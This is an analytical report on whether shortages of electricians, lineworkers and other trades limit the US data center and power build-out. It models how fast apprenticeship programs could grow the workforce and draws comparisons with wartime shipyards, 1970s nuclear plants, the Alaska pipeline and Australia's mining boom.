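Chmura's test shows most clearly when a local market runs short of workers. Two occupations were scarce with an average crew, and ten were scarce with the peak crew. The test counts a trade as scarce if it has fewer than 50 potential candidates for each opening, a rule of thumb from companies choosing where to build. Employers could still fill every job in a trade well below 50 by raising pay. On the other hand, the test models only one building in one region. Abilene's peak workforce was 12 times the size of the one in the test, and contractors there recruited across the country.

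### Labor against the other limits

Accounts of the data center industry usually rank power above labor as a constraint on new projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, for example, calls power availability the primary constraint and skilled labor a significant secondary one. Contractors rank labor first. The two rankings are compatible, because a contractor usually joins a project after the owner has found land and applied for power, so surveys of builders rarely include projects that never get a grid connection.

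*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) describes findings from Currence, an energy data firm that tracks 777 announced data centers of more than 50 MW. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW to open in 2026, but by July only about 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Currence expects 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. Based on its own numbers, the share would be closer to 70%, because a building typically takes 12 to 18 months and the 11 GW had less than six months left.

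A shortage of electricians can't explain why those 11 GW had no construction site. Difficulty getting power is the more likely reason for much of that capacity, and local opposition for some of the rest. Residents in several places blame data centers for higher electricity bills, and some operators now have to supply their own power. Fewer than 10% of the projects Currence tracks plan to generate some or all of their power on site, but those projects account for nearly half of the announced capacity. *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support* (Thompson, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive recruiter, cites steps that even Texas has taken to slow development.

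Transformers and turbines are part of the power problem. Waits for substations and high-voltage cable are well beyond historical norms, according to a Goldman Sachs paper summarized by Lichtenberg. Waits for generation depend on the kind of plant. Crusoe had 350 MW running at Abilene 13 months after it ordered its first turbines, while the utility's gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus are not due until about the end of 2028.

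The effect of chip supply is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware lists graphics processors and memory among the goods in short supply, so many buyers can't get as many as they want. But chips are not the limit for an owner like Microsoft, which has had some in storage because it lacked buildings with power to run them.

The evidence supports ranking power supply, including the equipment that delivers it, as the largest limit on new capacity in the United States in 2026. Permits and opposition rank second, stopping some projects before they begin. Labor ranks third, affecting sites already under construction, mainly at their peaks and in regions with several large projects. It probably delays other kinds of building more than it delays data centers. Chips could rank anywhere from first to last, depending on the owner.

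That order understates labor in one respect, because building the power supply also takes workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that the country will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, including 207,000 in transmission and distribution jobs that take three to four years to learn. Goldman's paper recommends investing in companies that relieve such bottlenecks. The 207,000 must also include more than lineworkers, since there were only about 120,000 of them in 2023. But pay in line construction has risen nearly three times as fast as in the private sector overall.

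### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI records when land clearing or construction visibly starts at each large US campus, when the campus first shows signs of operation, and when the whole facility can draw 1 GW. The 1.2 GW Abilene campus has eight buildings of roughly 150 MW each, so it needs seven of them to pass 1 GW. It therefore reached 1 GW around the start of November 2026, about 29 months after land clearing began and 13 months after its first building was fully running.

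This pace shows that thousands of workers can be enough for one site, but not that twenty sites competing for the same traveling crews could match it. These dates also don't reveal labor delays well. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and a building full of equipment but short of electricians would look ready from above. Abilene's first building took nearly twice that long to reach full operation, though its builder blamed crowded rooms more than a lack of workers.

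### China and the Gulf states

China's construction industry employs roughly 50 million people, about six times as many as the American one and about one and a half times as many relative to population. A long property slump has also left many of them looking for work. The effect is visible in power construction. China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to the same OpenAI letter. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which need different trades from gas plants and run for fewer hours, so the totals overstate its lead in usable power. Still, a country that builds on that scale will probably run out of advanced chips, which the United States has restricted from sale to China, before it runs out of electricians.

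In the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, foreigners make up the great majority of the workforce, and contractors recruit construction workers mainly from South Asia. A Gulf government that wants to double the number of electricians on a campus can, within months, admit workers already trained abroad rather than spend years training them.

Fortune reports that the US immigration crackdown has largely cut off a traditional source of construction workers. In AGC's 2026 survey, 71% of firms reported no effect from the crackdown in the previous six months, but 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers. Axios' *BlackRock's new AI warning* (2026) reports that immigration agents targeted construction workers on their way to Meta's site in Louisiana.

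Importing workers can speed up one country's build-out much more easily than the world's, because electricians who leave Mumbai for Abu Dhabi are no longer available in Mumbai. The chief executive of Saint-Gobain, which sells building materials to hundreds of data center projects, says the labor shortages he sees in North America are starting to appear in Europe.

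## How fast can the trades train more people?

A much larger build-out will eventually require training new workers. An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, and in 2025 there were too few registered apprenticeships even to replace retiring electricians. On the most favorable plausible assumptions, the number of electricians could double in about five years.

### From applicant to journeyman

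Most electricians learn through apprenticeships, which combine a paid job with classes and require a high school diploma. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* describes an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. This Old House's *What You Need to Know About a Career as an Electrician* gives 144 hours a year as a common amount of class time. Fore reports in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (2026) that one apprentice in Virginia could start on about $42,000 a year while taking classes two nights a week, and expected to earn about $71,000 as a journeyman.

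Beginners usually carry materials, bend conduit and pull wire alongside a journeyman. In later years they connect cables, build panels and work from drawings with less supervision. Licensing rules reserve work on live equipment for fully trained journeymen, according to CSIS. Most states also require electricians to pass a test on the National Electrical Code and local rules. A journeyman may then work alone and can later qualify as a master electrician.

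Lineworkers train for less time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* puts the training program at up to three years and the time to reach journey level at three or four years of work. The trade has no mandatory certification, but workers who drive heavy trucks usually need a commercial license. Trainees typically begin on the ground, sending up tools and materials, then learn to climb and to work on lines without power before live ones. Employers have little room to skip steps because a mistake at high voltage can kill.

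Wind turbine technicians usually have a technical school certificate and about a year of on-the-job training. Gas turbine installers often start as millwrights, whose apprenticeship usually takes four years, and then take the manufacturer's courses on particular machines. Wisconsin employers signed up only 53 new millwright apprentices in 2024, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Apprenticeship Cancellation Rates By Trade* (2025). The North American head of human resources at Siemens Energy, which makes gas turbines, said the company has more trouble hiring blue-collar workers than engineers, in a briefing quoted in The Washington Post's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026).

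### How many start, finish and leave

Half of the roughly 135,000 apprentice electricians in 2025 were in non-union programs, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *IEC Celebrates National Apprenticeship Week, Supports Efforts To Modernize Apprenticeship System*. A contractors' association that Fore cites reports that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. A lack of interest therefore does not seem to be what limits training.

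Estimates of how many apprentices finish vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Srikanth, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, followed 335,212 construction apprentices who started between 2013 and mid-2023. Of these, 24.8% had completed and 35.0% were still training, so the often-quoted completion rate of "around 25%" is too low. About 20% quit in the first year. Among those who began the second year, 13.5% quit during it, and the rate fell to 5.5% in the fifth. Together, the yearly rates imply that about 54% would last through a five-year program.

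Electricians do better than that average. Srikanth and colleagues found higher odds of quitting in almost every other trade. Of the construction electricians who started apprenticeships in Wisconsin between 2013 and 2018, 37% to 44% have canceled. *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the union program for inside wiremen, who wire buildings, has about 40,000 apprentices and loses 32% of them. So probably about 60% of electrician apprentices finish. The American Institutes for Research's *Improving Apprenticeship Completion Rates* gives a federal completion rate below 35% for 2021, but that figure covers apprentices in all occupations.

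Fore reports that about 20,000 electricians are likely to retire each year. That is 2.9% of the roughly 686,000 who are not apprentices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 72,700 openings a year, only about 7,600 of them from new jobs. The other 65,000, equal to 7.9% of the workforce, replace people who retire, stop working or change occupation. Independent Electrical Contractors says the country needs 80,000 "net new" electricians a year, but that is close to the bureau's forecast for all openings, about nine in ten of which are replacements.

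Lineworkers leave at a similar rate. The trade had 127,400 jobs in 2024 and has 10,700 openings a year. About 9,900 of those openings, equal to 7.7% of the workforce, replace workers who leave. The trade had 15,249 apprentices in 2022, according to *Apprenticeships 2022 Beyond Construction Trades* (2023). The Department of Energy estimates that 40% of electric utility workers will be eligible to retire by 2030.

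### A simple model of growth

Growth in the number of journeymen depends on four quantities:

yearly growth ≈ c × r / T − d

Here c is the share of apprentices who complete training, r is the number of apprentices per journeyman, T is the length of training in years, and d is the share of journeymen who leave each year. Suppose a town has 100 journeymen and 100 apprentices, half the apprentices will finish, and training takes five years. Ten apprentices then qualify each year. If four journeymen leave each year, the trade grows by 6% a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 12 years.

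| Case | c | r | T | d | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4% | 6% | 12 years |
| Electricians in 2025, counting only retirements | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.9% | −0.5% | Shrinks |
| Electricians in 2025, counting all leavers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 7.9% | −5.5% | Shrinks |
| Lineworkers, counting all leavers | 0.6 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 7.7% | −5.3% | Shrinks |
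| Most favorable plausible case | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 3% | 17% | 4.4 years |

The lineworker row assumes that they complete at the same rate as electricians.

Neither trade is shrinking. Employment at electrical contractors grew 1.4% in 2025. The formula counts only people who finish a registered apprenticeship, and many electricians never do. Some learn in a contractor's own program, start as helpers, arrive from abroad or return from other work. Some who quit an apprenticeship keep working in the trade. The formula also subtracts apprentices who leave twice, first through c and again through the 7.9% exit rate.

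The favorable case assumes a completion rate of 0.8, which is roughly what the best-paid trades achieve. Elevator constructors, whose median pay is $109,910, have about half the odds of quitting that electricians do. The case also assumes one apprentice per journeyman, a common legal maximum, and four years of training, the short end of the normal range. Its exit rate of 3% would mean that almost nobody left except to retire.

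Even in this case the formula is somewhat too optimistic, because it assumes that apprentices are spread evenly across the years of training. In a fast-growing trade, beginners outnumber those near the end. This lowers growth from 17% to about 13% a year and raises the doubling time to about five and a half years. Dropouts have the opposite effect, since most quit early and those who remain are more likely to finish, so five years is a fair middle estimate. An economy in explosive growth would double in half that time.

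Changes in the number of new apprentices also take years to affect the number of qualified workers. In Alaska, new registrations fell by 107 in fiscal year 2025, while completions rose by 78, to 410, because larger groups from earlier years were finishing, according to the Alaska Workforce Investment Board's *Alaska Apprenticeships* (2026). Raising the national ratio for electricians from 0.2 to 1 would require about 550,000 more apprentices, none of whom would qualify for at least four years.

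But the formula leaves out the work apprentices do while they learn. At the electricians' local near Washington, D.C., they start at about $26 an hour, 44% of the journeyman's $59.50. Suppose an apprentice averages half a journeyman's output over the program and needs a tenth of a journeyman's time for supervision, for a net gain of 0.4 journeymen. Raising the ratio of apprentices to journeymen from 0.2 to 1 would then increase the trade's total labor by about 30% as soon as employers had hired the apprentices. That is as much as two years of growth in the favorable case.

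### What limits each term

The number of apprentices per journeyman has the most room to rise. Registered programs must set a maximum ratio because it is dangerous for beginners to work around electricity unsupervised, but electricians nationally average only one apprentice for every five journeymen. The maximum can limit a particular contractor or site even if it doesn't limit the national total.

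CSIS says a shortage of instructors is arguably the most acute limit on training. Electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000. The gap would be cheap to close. If each apprentice needs 144 class hours a year, classes have 20 students and each instructor teaches 1,000 hours a year, 550,000 more apprentices would need about 4,000 more instructors. Paying each of them an extra $50,000 would cost about $200 million a year, roughly what an owner loses when one finished Abilene building stands idle for three months.

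Training sites cost more. CSIS estimates that a specialized facility with high-voltage equipment and liquid-cooling mock-ups costs $5 million to $10 million. If each served 500 apprentices, the 1,100 facilities needed would cost $5.5 billion to $11 billion. The high figure is about a third of the cost of the Abilene campus, but the schools that would have to build the facilities don't have the budgets of technology companies.

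Employers may limit training more than classrooms do, because an apprenticeship is a job that someone has to offer. A contractor who takes on a beginner in 2026 is betting that there will be work until 2030 or 2031, but CSIS's low scenario has AI investment peaking in 2025. In the 2008 recession, nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members was out of work.

Regulation may also hold back hiring. Independent Electrical Contractors, whose members are mostly non-union, accuses some state agencies of rejecting non-union programs to protect unions. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026, the START Act, would make state agencies decide on complete applications within 90 days. In November 2026 the Labor Department removed affirmative-action paperwork from registered programs. *Labor Cut $100 Million of Apprenticeship Red Tape* (Gayed, 2026) gives the department's estimate that this saves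 $100 million a year, or about $140 per apprentice, which is unlikely to change many hiring decisions.

In programs that count hours, an apprentice working 60 hours a week could reach 8,000 in under three years, if the classes kept pace. Workers with military or construction experience may also qualify for a shorter program. A boom may shorten training too. Using data from the early 1990s, Bilginsoy (2003), in *The Hazards of Training*, found that apprenticeships took longer when unemployment was higher, presumably because apprentices without work can't accumulate hours.

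Whether apprentices finish depends heavily on money. Rege and colleagues surveyed 2,011 current inside wireman apprentices and 149 who had quit. Those who had quit gave low pay as their main reason for leaving. Among current apprentices, 51% said travel costs were a challenge. Support at work also seems to matter, since 76% of current apprentices had a supportive mentor on the job, compared with 49% of those who quit. The group who quit is small and may not be typical, but most of them left in the first or second year, which matches the national pattern. Help with costs in those years could therefore do more than the same money spent later. Data center projects could raise completion rates by paying apprentices more, or lower them by drawing apprentices away before they finish.

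Age makes the exit rate hard to reduce. McKinsey estimates in *Tradespeople wanted* that 30% of union electricians will reach retirement age within a decade, and many construction workers leave in their late fifties because the work is hard on the body. They could still teach, and CSIS recommends stipends to draw early retirees into teaching.

### The 50% target and progress toward it

CSIS concludes that in its high scenario the United States must expand apprenticeship programs by at least 50% by 2030. Recent trends make this feasible. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* reports that since 2020 the number of construction apprentices has grown more than 60% in non-union programs and about 20% in union programs, which still train 68% of the total. These figures imply overall growth of about 30% in five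 years, or about 5% a year. Growing 50% between 2025 and 2030 would require about 8% a year.

Energy apprenticeships have already grown faster than that. Programs in the industry served 18,829 apprentices in fiscal year 2021 and 29,081 in 2025, an increase of 54% in four years, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Energy* (2026). Even so, the department says energy workers are retiring faster than new apprentices are training. In Wisconsin, the number of new construction electrician apprentices rose from 308 in 2013 to 749 in 2024, or about 8% a year.

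Meeting the target would help less by 2030 than its size suggests. A 50% increase in electrician apprentices would mean about 67,500 more people in training and, eventually, some 8,000 more journeymen a year, or 1.2% of the trade. Most apprentices hired from 2026 on would still be training when CSIS's scenario ends, so until then they would contribute mainly through their work as apprentices. CSIS also warns that growing programs quickly can lower training quality and safety.

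Government programs have been more modest so far. A 2025 executive order set a goal of more than a million active apprentices in all occupations. The total rose 8% a year from nearly 318,000 in fiscal year 2014 to about 680,000 in 2024, according to CC Daily's *New stats on registered apprenticeships*. In fiscal year 2025, which was half over when the order came, it rose about 3%, to roughly 700,000. Virginia Works (2026), the state workforce agency, plans to use a $2.2 million federal grant to increase its apprentices from just over 15,000 to about 18,400. That is about $650 for each additional apprentice, so employers would have to pay nearly all the cost.

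Wisconsin had a record 18,533 apprentices in 2025, 6.2% more than a year earlier and 88% more than in 2012, according to the state's *2025 Year in Review*. It is hard to say how much of this growth any program caused. The St. Louis Fed's *Exploring Apprenticeship Growth during the Past Two Economic Expansions* (2026) shows that apprenticeships in its district also rose after the last two recessions, especially in construction and health care, so part of the growth follows the business cycle.

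Technology companies have contributed small amounts. Google pledged $15 million and partnered with the Electrical Training Alliance, which runs the inside wireman program. The money would come to $375 for each of that program's 40,000 apprentices. Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker TSMC have partnered with community colleges. Private schools have also responded to demand, but from a low base. Enrollment in electrical courses at one Midwestern chain rose more than 400% in four years, to nearly 400 students.

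### Faster ways to add labor

Overtime is the quickest way to add labor. If a quarter of electricians worked 50 hours a week instead of 40, they would supply the labor of about 51,000 more people. At the rates above, registered programs turn out about 16,000 electricians a year, so they would take more than three years to match that. The average week at electrical contractors was still under 40 hours in September 2026, so there is room for longer hours. The gain shrinks if long weeks continue, because tired crews get less done per hour and make more mistakes.

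Higher pay can draw workers from other regions and other jobs. At the Washington local, where journeymen earn about twice the national median wage, membership has doubled since 2018 to more than 14,700. Some of these members probably came from non-union firms or other states, so the trade as a whole gained fewer workers than the local did. Higher pay could also bring back people who have left the trade. At the bureau's forecast rate, about 325,000 electricians would leave over five years, and bringing back a tenth of them would add as many workers as two years of registered completions. There is little direct evidence on how many would return. Persuading everyone close to retirement to stay one more year would add about 20,000 workers.

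Transfers from other kinds of building can be larger than any of these. Moving 2% of existing electricians to data centers would supply as many people as a year of registered completions, but would leave other employers, such as Abilene's homebuilders, with fewer. Electricians used to wiring houses need extra training in high-density power. Distance also limits transfers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says electricians commute up to 75 miles or move temporarily to work at the company's sites.

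Admitting workers who are already trained avoids the wait for training, as it does in the Gulf states. Admitting 50,000 qualified electricians would match the number who complete registered apprenticeships in three years. CSIS recommends immigration for the short run, with bridge courses to prepare foreign-trained workers for American licenses. Existing visas are a poor fit. H-2B, the main program for temporary workers outside farming, has a basic cap of 66,000 a year for all occupations. The immigration crackdown of 2025 and 2026 has moved policy away from admitting more workers.

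License recognition between states, which CSIS wants, would help less than its supporters suggest. It seems reasonable because state tests draw on the same national code, but it would add no electricians to the country as a whole. Licensing also hasn't stopped crews from traveling to Abilene from across the country, and lineworkers don't need license recognition.

Short courses could let the existing journeymen complete more work. A beginner can learn to pull cable, mount cable trays or install racks in weeks, leaving connections and testing to a journeyman. If these narrow tasks took up half the electrical hours on a site, the same journeymen could in principle wire twice as much, less the time they spent checking the work. In July 2026, federal Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, began to cover some courses as short as eight weeks. The union trade already has a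 grade, construction wireman, for workers outside the apprenticeship. In the survey by Rege and colleagues, 35% of apprentices had worked in that grade or as construction electricians, so narrow jobs can also lead into full training. American shipyards split up skilled work like this on a much larger scale during the Second World War.

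## How did past building booms cope with a shortage of skilled workers?

American shipyards employed 168,000 people in June 1940 and about 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). Employment doubled about every 12 and a half months for three and a half years, nearly five times as fast as the number of electricians could plausibly grow today in the most favorable case. Few of the new workers served an apprenticeship. Later booms in nuclear plants, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Australian mining and gas relied much more on workers who already had a trade.

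### Shipyards in the Second World War

About 15% of American workers were unemployed in 1940, but few of those near the shipyards had the skills the yards needed. *Ships for Freedom*, a 1941 pamphlet from the government's Office of Production Management, reports that the yards quickly ran out of qualified unemployed workers and were short of some trades by that fall. At one point, public employment offices could fill fewer than 2% of the openings for loftsmen, the highly skilled workers who draw a ship's parts at full size to make patterns. Shipfitters, ship carpenters and shop electricians were also scarce.

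At first the shipyards hired from one another, as data center contractors do now. Of 1,580 skilled workers hired by five Atlantic yards in the second half of 1940, a third came from other states and a tenth came straight from other shipyards or from machine tool and aircraft plants, which the defense program also needed. The industry called this raiding "scamping", and it was hard to stop while pay differed so much between yards. Skilled burners and welders on the Atlantic coast averaged 62 cents an hour at one yard and $1.27 at another.

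In November 1940 the US government set up a committee of unions, shipbuilders, the Navy and the Maritime Commission (the agency that ordered cargo ships). Regional conferences then agreed on a basic wage for skilled mechanics, which in 1941 was $1.12 an hour on both the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and agreed to ban strikes, lockouts and limits on output. Later agreements on the Pacific coast also restricted workers' moves between yards. These measures discouraged yards from poaching each other's workers but didn't increase the number of skilled workers. Yards got the extra labor by changing the work so that beginners could do it.

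The Maritime Commission chose a plain cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, that yards could build in large numbers from standard parts. Most yards welded the hulls, so crews didn't have to punch, drill, ream and precisely line up the thousands of holes that a riveted hull needs. Crews also built large sections on the ground, in some yards entire deckhouses before anyone laid the keel, and cranes lifted them into place. On the ground, crews had more room and could turn a section so that most of its welds lay flat. Flat welds are the easiest to learn, so a beginner could make useful welds all day without knowing the rest of a shipbuilder's job.

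During the Second World War, shipyards shortened training and hired more women. The shipyard at South Portland, Maine, paid newcomers to attend thirty-day training programs, according to the Historical Marker Project's *The Work Force*. More than 3,700 women worked there, many as welders and others as machinists, crane operators, burners and pipe coverers. Across all private shipyards, women rose from 0.5% of wage earners in March 1942 to 11.5% in November 1944.

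The yards also needed people who could teach. A federal program called Training Within Industry gave short courses to supervisors in war plants. Its best-known course took ten hours and taught supervisors to break a job into steps, demonstrate it, have the learner do it while explaining each step, and check back later. More than 1.6 million supervisors across all industries completed a course. The program's effect on the hours needed per ship is hard to isolate because the yards changed so much else in the same years.

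In June 1943 private shipyards classed 57% of their workers as craftsmen of some grade and only 4.9% as apprentices or learners. These titles are a poor guide to skill. Pacific yards ranked 49% of their workers as first-class craftsmen and Atlantic yards only 20%, partly because the main union contract on the Pacific coast recognized just one class of craftsman. Welding, the trade the yards had simplified most, was also the largest, with 15% of workers, while electricians made up under 7%.

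Hours per ship fell steeply as each yard repeated the design. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data to show the average hours per ship for successive groups of ten ships at the four yards that each delivered more than 300. The last column is the average of the four yards.

| Ships in order of delivery | Yard A | Yard B | Yard C | Yard D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1,024,000 hours | 1,009,000 | 899,000 | 1,241,000 | 1,043,000 |
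| 91 to 100 | 616,000 | 544,000 | 437,000 | 515,000 | 528,000 |
| 191 to 200 | 515,000 | 301,000 | 348,000 | 421,000 | 396,000 |
| 291 to 300 | 485,000 | 275,000 | 327,000 | 448,000 | 384,000 |

The average fell by 63%. The bureau reports a fall of 71%, but that figure compares the last row with the first ten ships at all 16 yards, and some of the other yards started out much less efficient. Building time fell even more. At the nine yards that delivered at least 100 Liberty ships, the first ship took an average of 237 days from keel laying to delivery, and the 41st to 50th took an average of 59.

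Economists summarize such a fall with a learning curve:

hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

Each doubling of the number of ships built multiplies the hours per ship by 2^(−b), and the learning rate is the percentage saved per doubling. The four yards went through about 5.75 doublings between their first ten ships and the group ending with the 300th. Hours per ship fell 63% over that span, which gives a learning rate of about 16%. Most of the saving came early, because a yard that has built 200 ships must build another 200 to double its total.

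Workers getting better at their jobs explains only part of the fall, despite the name "learning curve". The bureau attributes some of it to roomy sites, all-welded hulls and cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20. The economist Peter Thompson, who reexamined the wartime records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), attributes part of the gain to equipment that the yards added during the program and part to a decline in the quality of the ships.

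High labor turnover is also evidence against crediting the gains to individual skill. In 1943 private yards lost 119 workers for every 100 they employed, including 78 who quit, yet hours per ship kept falling. A stable core of experienced people may have remained, but much of the improvement must have come from things that stayed when workers left, such as the layout of the yard, the cranes and the order of the steps.

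The improvement was also tied to the ship's design. In 1944 some yards switched to the faster Victory ship. For one cargo version, each yard's first five ships took about 1.1 million labor hours apiece, when the largest Liberty yards needed fewer than 400,000 per ship. A simpler version, which the bureau calls practically a sister ship to the Liberty, averaged 668,000 hours over its first 16 vessels. That is about half what the first Liberty ships had taken, so yards kept much of their gains when the new design was close to the old one.

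Building ships this quickly had drawbacks. Average hourly earnings in private yards rose from 85 cents at the start of 1940 to $1.41 in November 1944, or about 11% a year, although part of that was overtime pay. In 1943, private yards had 31.2 injuries per million hours worked, and the Navy's own yards had 15.2. Private yards had grown almost eighteenfold since the start of 1940 and Navy yards about sixfold, so inexperience is a plausible reason for the gap, though the two groups did different work. The private rate fell to 23.8 in the first ten months of 1944. Hundreds of welded ships developed cracks, but a House committee counted only five of 2,570 Liberty ships lost to structural failure.

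Labor shortages in wartime shipyards took about three years to ease. They appeared in the fall of 1940, and employment peaked at the end of 1943, when monthly deliveries of merchant ships had risen tenfold in two years. During 1944 shipyard employment fell by 268,000, but the yards delivered slightly more merchant shipping by actual weight than in 1943. The government had greatly underestimated how many workers the yards would need. Early in 1941 it expected them to employ 530,000 people by September 1942, and in July 1941 it raised the forecast to 725,000. Actual employment in September 1942, on a slightly broader count, was 1.22 million.

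Liberty ships were one of the war's best production results. In American manufacturing as a whole, output per unit of labor and capital combined fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. The paper attributes the fall to sudden changes in what factories made, disruption from shortages, and supplies cut off by Japan's advance. A rushed build-out of many different products may therefore do worse than the shipyards did.

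### Nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s

Nuclear plants in the United States became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 plants and found that the construction cost per unit of capacity, excluding interest, more than doubled with each doubling of the total capacity built. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard reactor designs, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

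Falling productivity on site was a large part of the problem. The paper examines the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but the amount of concrete workers placed per hour fell by about 50% and the amount of steel by about 40%. The same building therefore took about twice as many hours of concrete work and two-thirds more hours of steel work. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but only a fifth to a sixth as fast.

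Regulation caused some of the decline. Productivity dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded more records of safe practice and placed inspectors on site. New requirements also kept changing the designs, which led to rework, and engineers had too little lead time before construction began. About 72% of the rise in total plant cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from direct site labor.

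The rest of the decline seems to be due to bad management. According to interviews, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas, or had schedules that clashed with other trades'. If managers had cut that share to 50%, the same crews would have done twice as much work.

Eash-Gates and colleagues do not measure how many craft workers the industry had or how many more it needed, so the decline is not evidence that utilities ran out of pipefitters. But a site that wastes three-quarters of its skilled hours needs four times as many skilled workers as it would if it wasted none, and from outside, that is hard to tell apart from a shortage. Crowding was a problem at Abilene too.

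The shortage eased only when utilities stopped ordering reactors, and reactor-building skills then declined. Plants begun after 1970 overran their budgets by an average of 241%. Only two nuclear projects, in Georgia and South Carolina, began construction between the 1990s and 2020. Their crews placed steel three to four times more slowly, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, than industry estimating guidelines assume. The builders used large prefabricated wall modules to save labor, but the modules needed extra quality checks. Gaps in skills and training probably also slowed the work. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

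### The Trans-Alaska Pipeline

Alaska had about 350,000 residents when construction of the oil pipeline began in 1974, far too few to supply the welders, pipefitters and equipment operators the job needed. At the peak in 1975, about 28,000 people worked on it. The builders attracted them mainly with high pay. In *The Alaskan Labor Market during the Pipeline Era*, Carrington (1996) found that wages in the state were very flexible and labor supply quite elastic, meaning that higher pay drew a comparatively large increase in work. People who were already working put in longer hours, and more people took jobs.

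Three things made staffing the pipeline easier than staffing a national build-out would be. Workers knew that the project was coming and would be temporary, so they could plan for a few seasons of hard, well-paid work and then go home. Construction unemployment in the United States averaged about 18% in 1975, so many experienced people were looking for jobs. And the project employed 28,000 people, under 1% of American construction workers. If the country had built twenty such pipelines at once, workers would probably have been much harder to find for the last of them.

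The Trans-Alaska Pipeline was a single design over 800 miles of varied ground, and its builders had more trouble recruiting workers than training them. Inspectors found that the X-ray records for many welds were missing, faulty or forged, and crews had to check and repair welds that were already buried. The cost rose from an estimate of about $900 million in the late 1960s to a final figure of about $8 billion. High pay, inflation, legal delays and a redesign that put about half the line above frozen ground all contributed to the increase. Thirty-two workers died during construction. The line carried its first oil in 1977, roughly three years after work began.

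### Australia's mining and gas boom

Australia's boom was slower than the American shipyards' and lasted longer. Mining investment rose from about 2% of the country's output in the mid-2000s to nearly 8% in 2013, as companies built iron ore and coal mines and plants to liquefy natural gas. Doyle (2014), an economist at Australia's central bank, estimates in *Labour Movements during the Resources Boom* that the number of construction workers on these sites rose from around 15,000 to around 90,000, doubling about every three years. The worker estimates come from the bank's conversations with businesses, since no official count exists.

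The companies strongly preferred hiring experienced, qualified workers to training new ones, and they had few openings for beginners. Around 45% of the people who started a new construction job between 2008 and 2012 had worked in construction the year before, compared with about 35% in the previous five years. Some of this increase may reflect workers changing jobs more often. Workers on the mining sites were somewhat more likely than other construction workers to be laborers or machine operators, despite having similar experience. Some skilled people had apparently taken simpler jobs because mining paid more.

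Many of these workers flew or drove in from Perth or regional Queensland for days or weeks at a time, then went home. They often stayed for one project of a few months, so turnover was high. Immigration helped less than people suggested in the public debate. At the 2013 peak, workers on temporary skilled visas made up just over 2% of the construction workforce in the mining states, and employers used the visas mainly for engineers and other professionals.

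Pay rose during Australia's mining boom because there was little spare labor. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Labour Market during and after the Terms of Trade Boom* describes a sharp rise in mining earnings early in the boom, as companies drew people from other sectors and from overseas. One construction and mining union sought a raise of almost 25% over four years, according to the BBC's *Australia faces wage inflation as mining fuels growth*. That is about 5.7% a year, close to the recent rise in pay at American electrical contractors. The Australian government fast-tracked visas, started an apprenticeship program for adults and tried to bring older workers back.

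High pay for jobs that needed little training also drew young people away from further study. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Education Choices and Labour Supply During the Mining Boom* (2019) found that fewer people in mining areas went on to tertiary study, because they could earn good money right away. This supplied 5% to 10% of the extra labor the mining states needed, but left the workforce somewhat less skilled later. Something similar may happen in Texas, where helpers leave local electrical contractors for data center sites before they finish learning the trade.

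Several of the gas projects ran far over budget. Chevron estimated in 2009 that its Gorgon plant, on an island off Western Australia, would cost US$37 billion, but by the end of 2013 its estimate was US$54 billion. The company's explanations included labor costs and productivity, but also the weather, the remote site and a strong Australian dollar, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the shortage of workers. The shortage eased after about eight years, when the investment ended. Running a mine or gas plant takes only about a third as many people as building it, and Doyle expected 60,000 construction jobs to disappear between 2014 and 2018.

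### What carries over to data centers and power plants

U.S. shipyards employed 1.7 million workers at their wartime peak, when the country had about 40% of today's population, and they reached that number in under four years. At the labor rates CSIS uses, building 100 GW of data centers a year along with their power supply would take about 1.1 million workers, or about 1.8 million using Abilene's hours for the data centers. In headcount alone, then, the United States has built up a workforce of about this size before.

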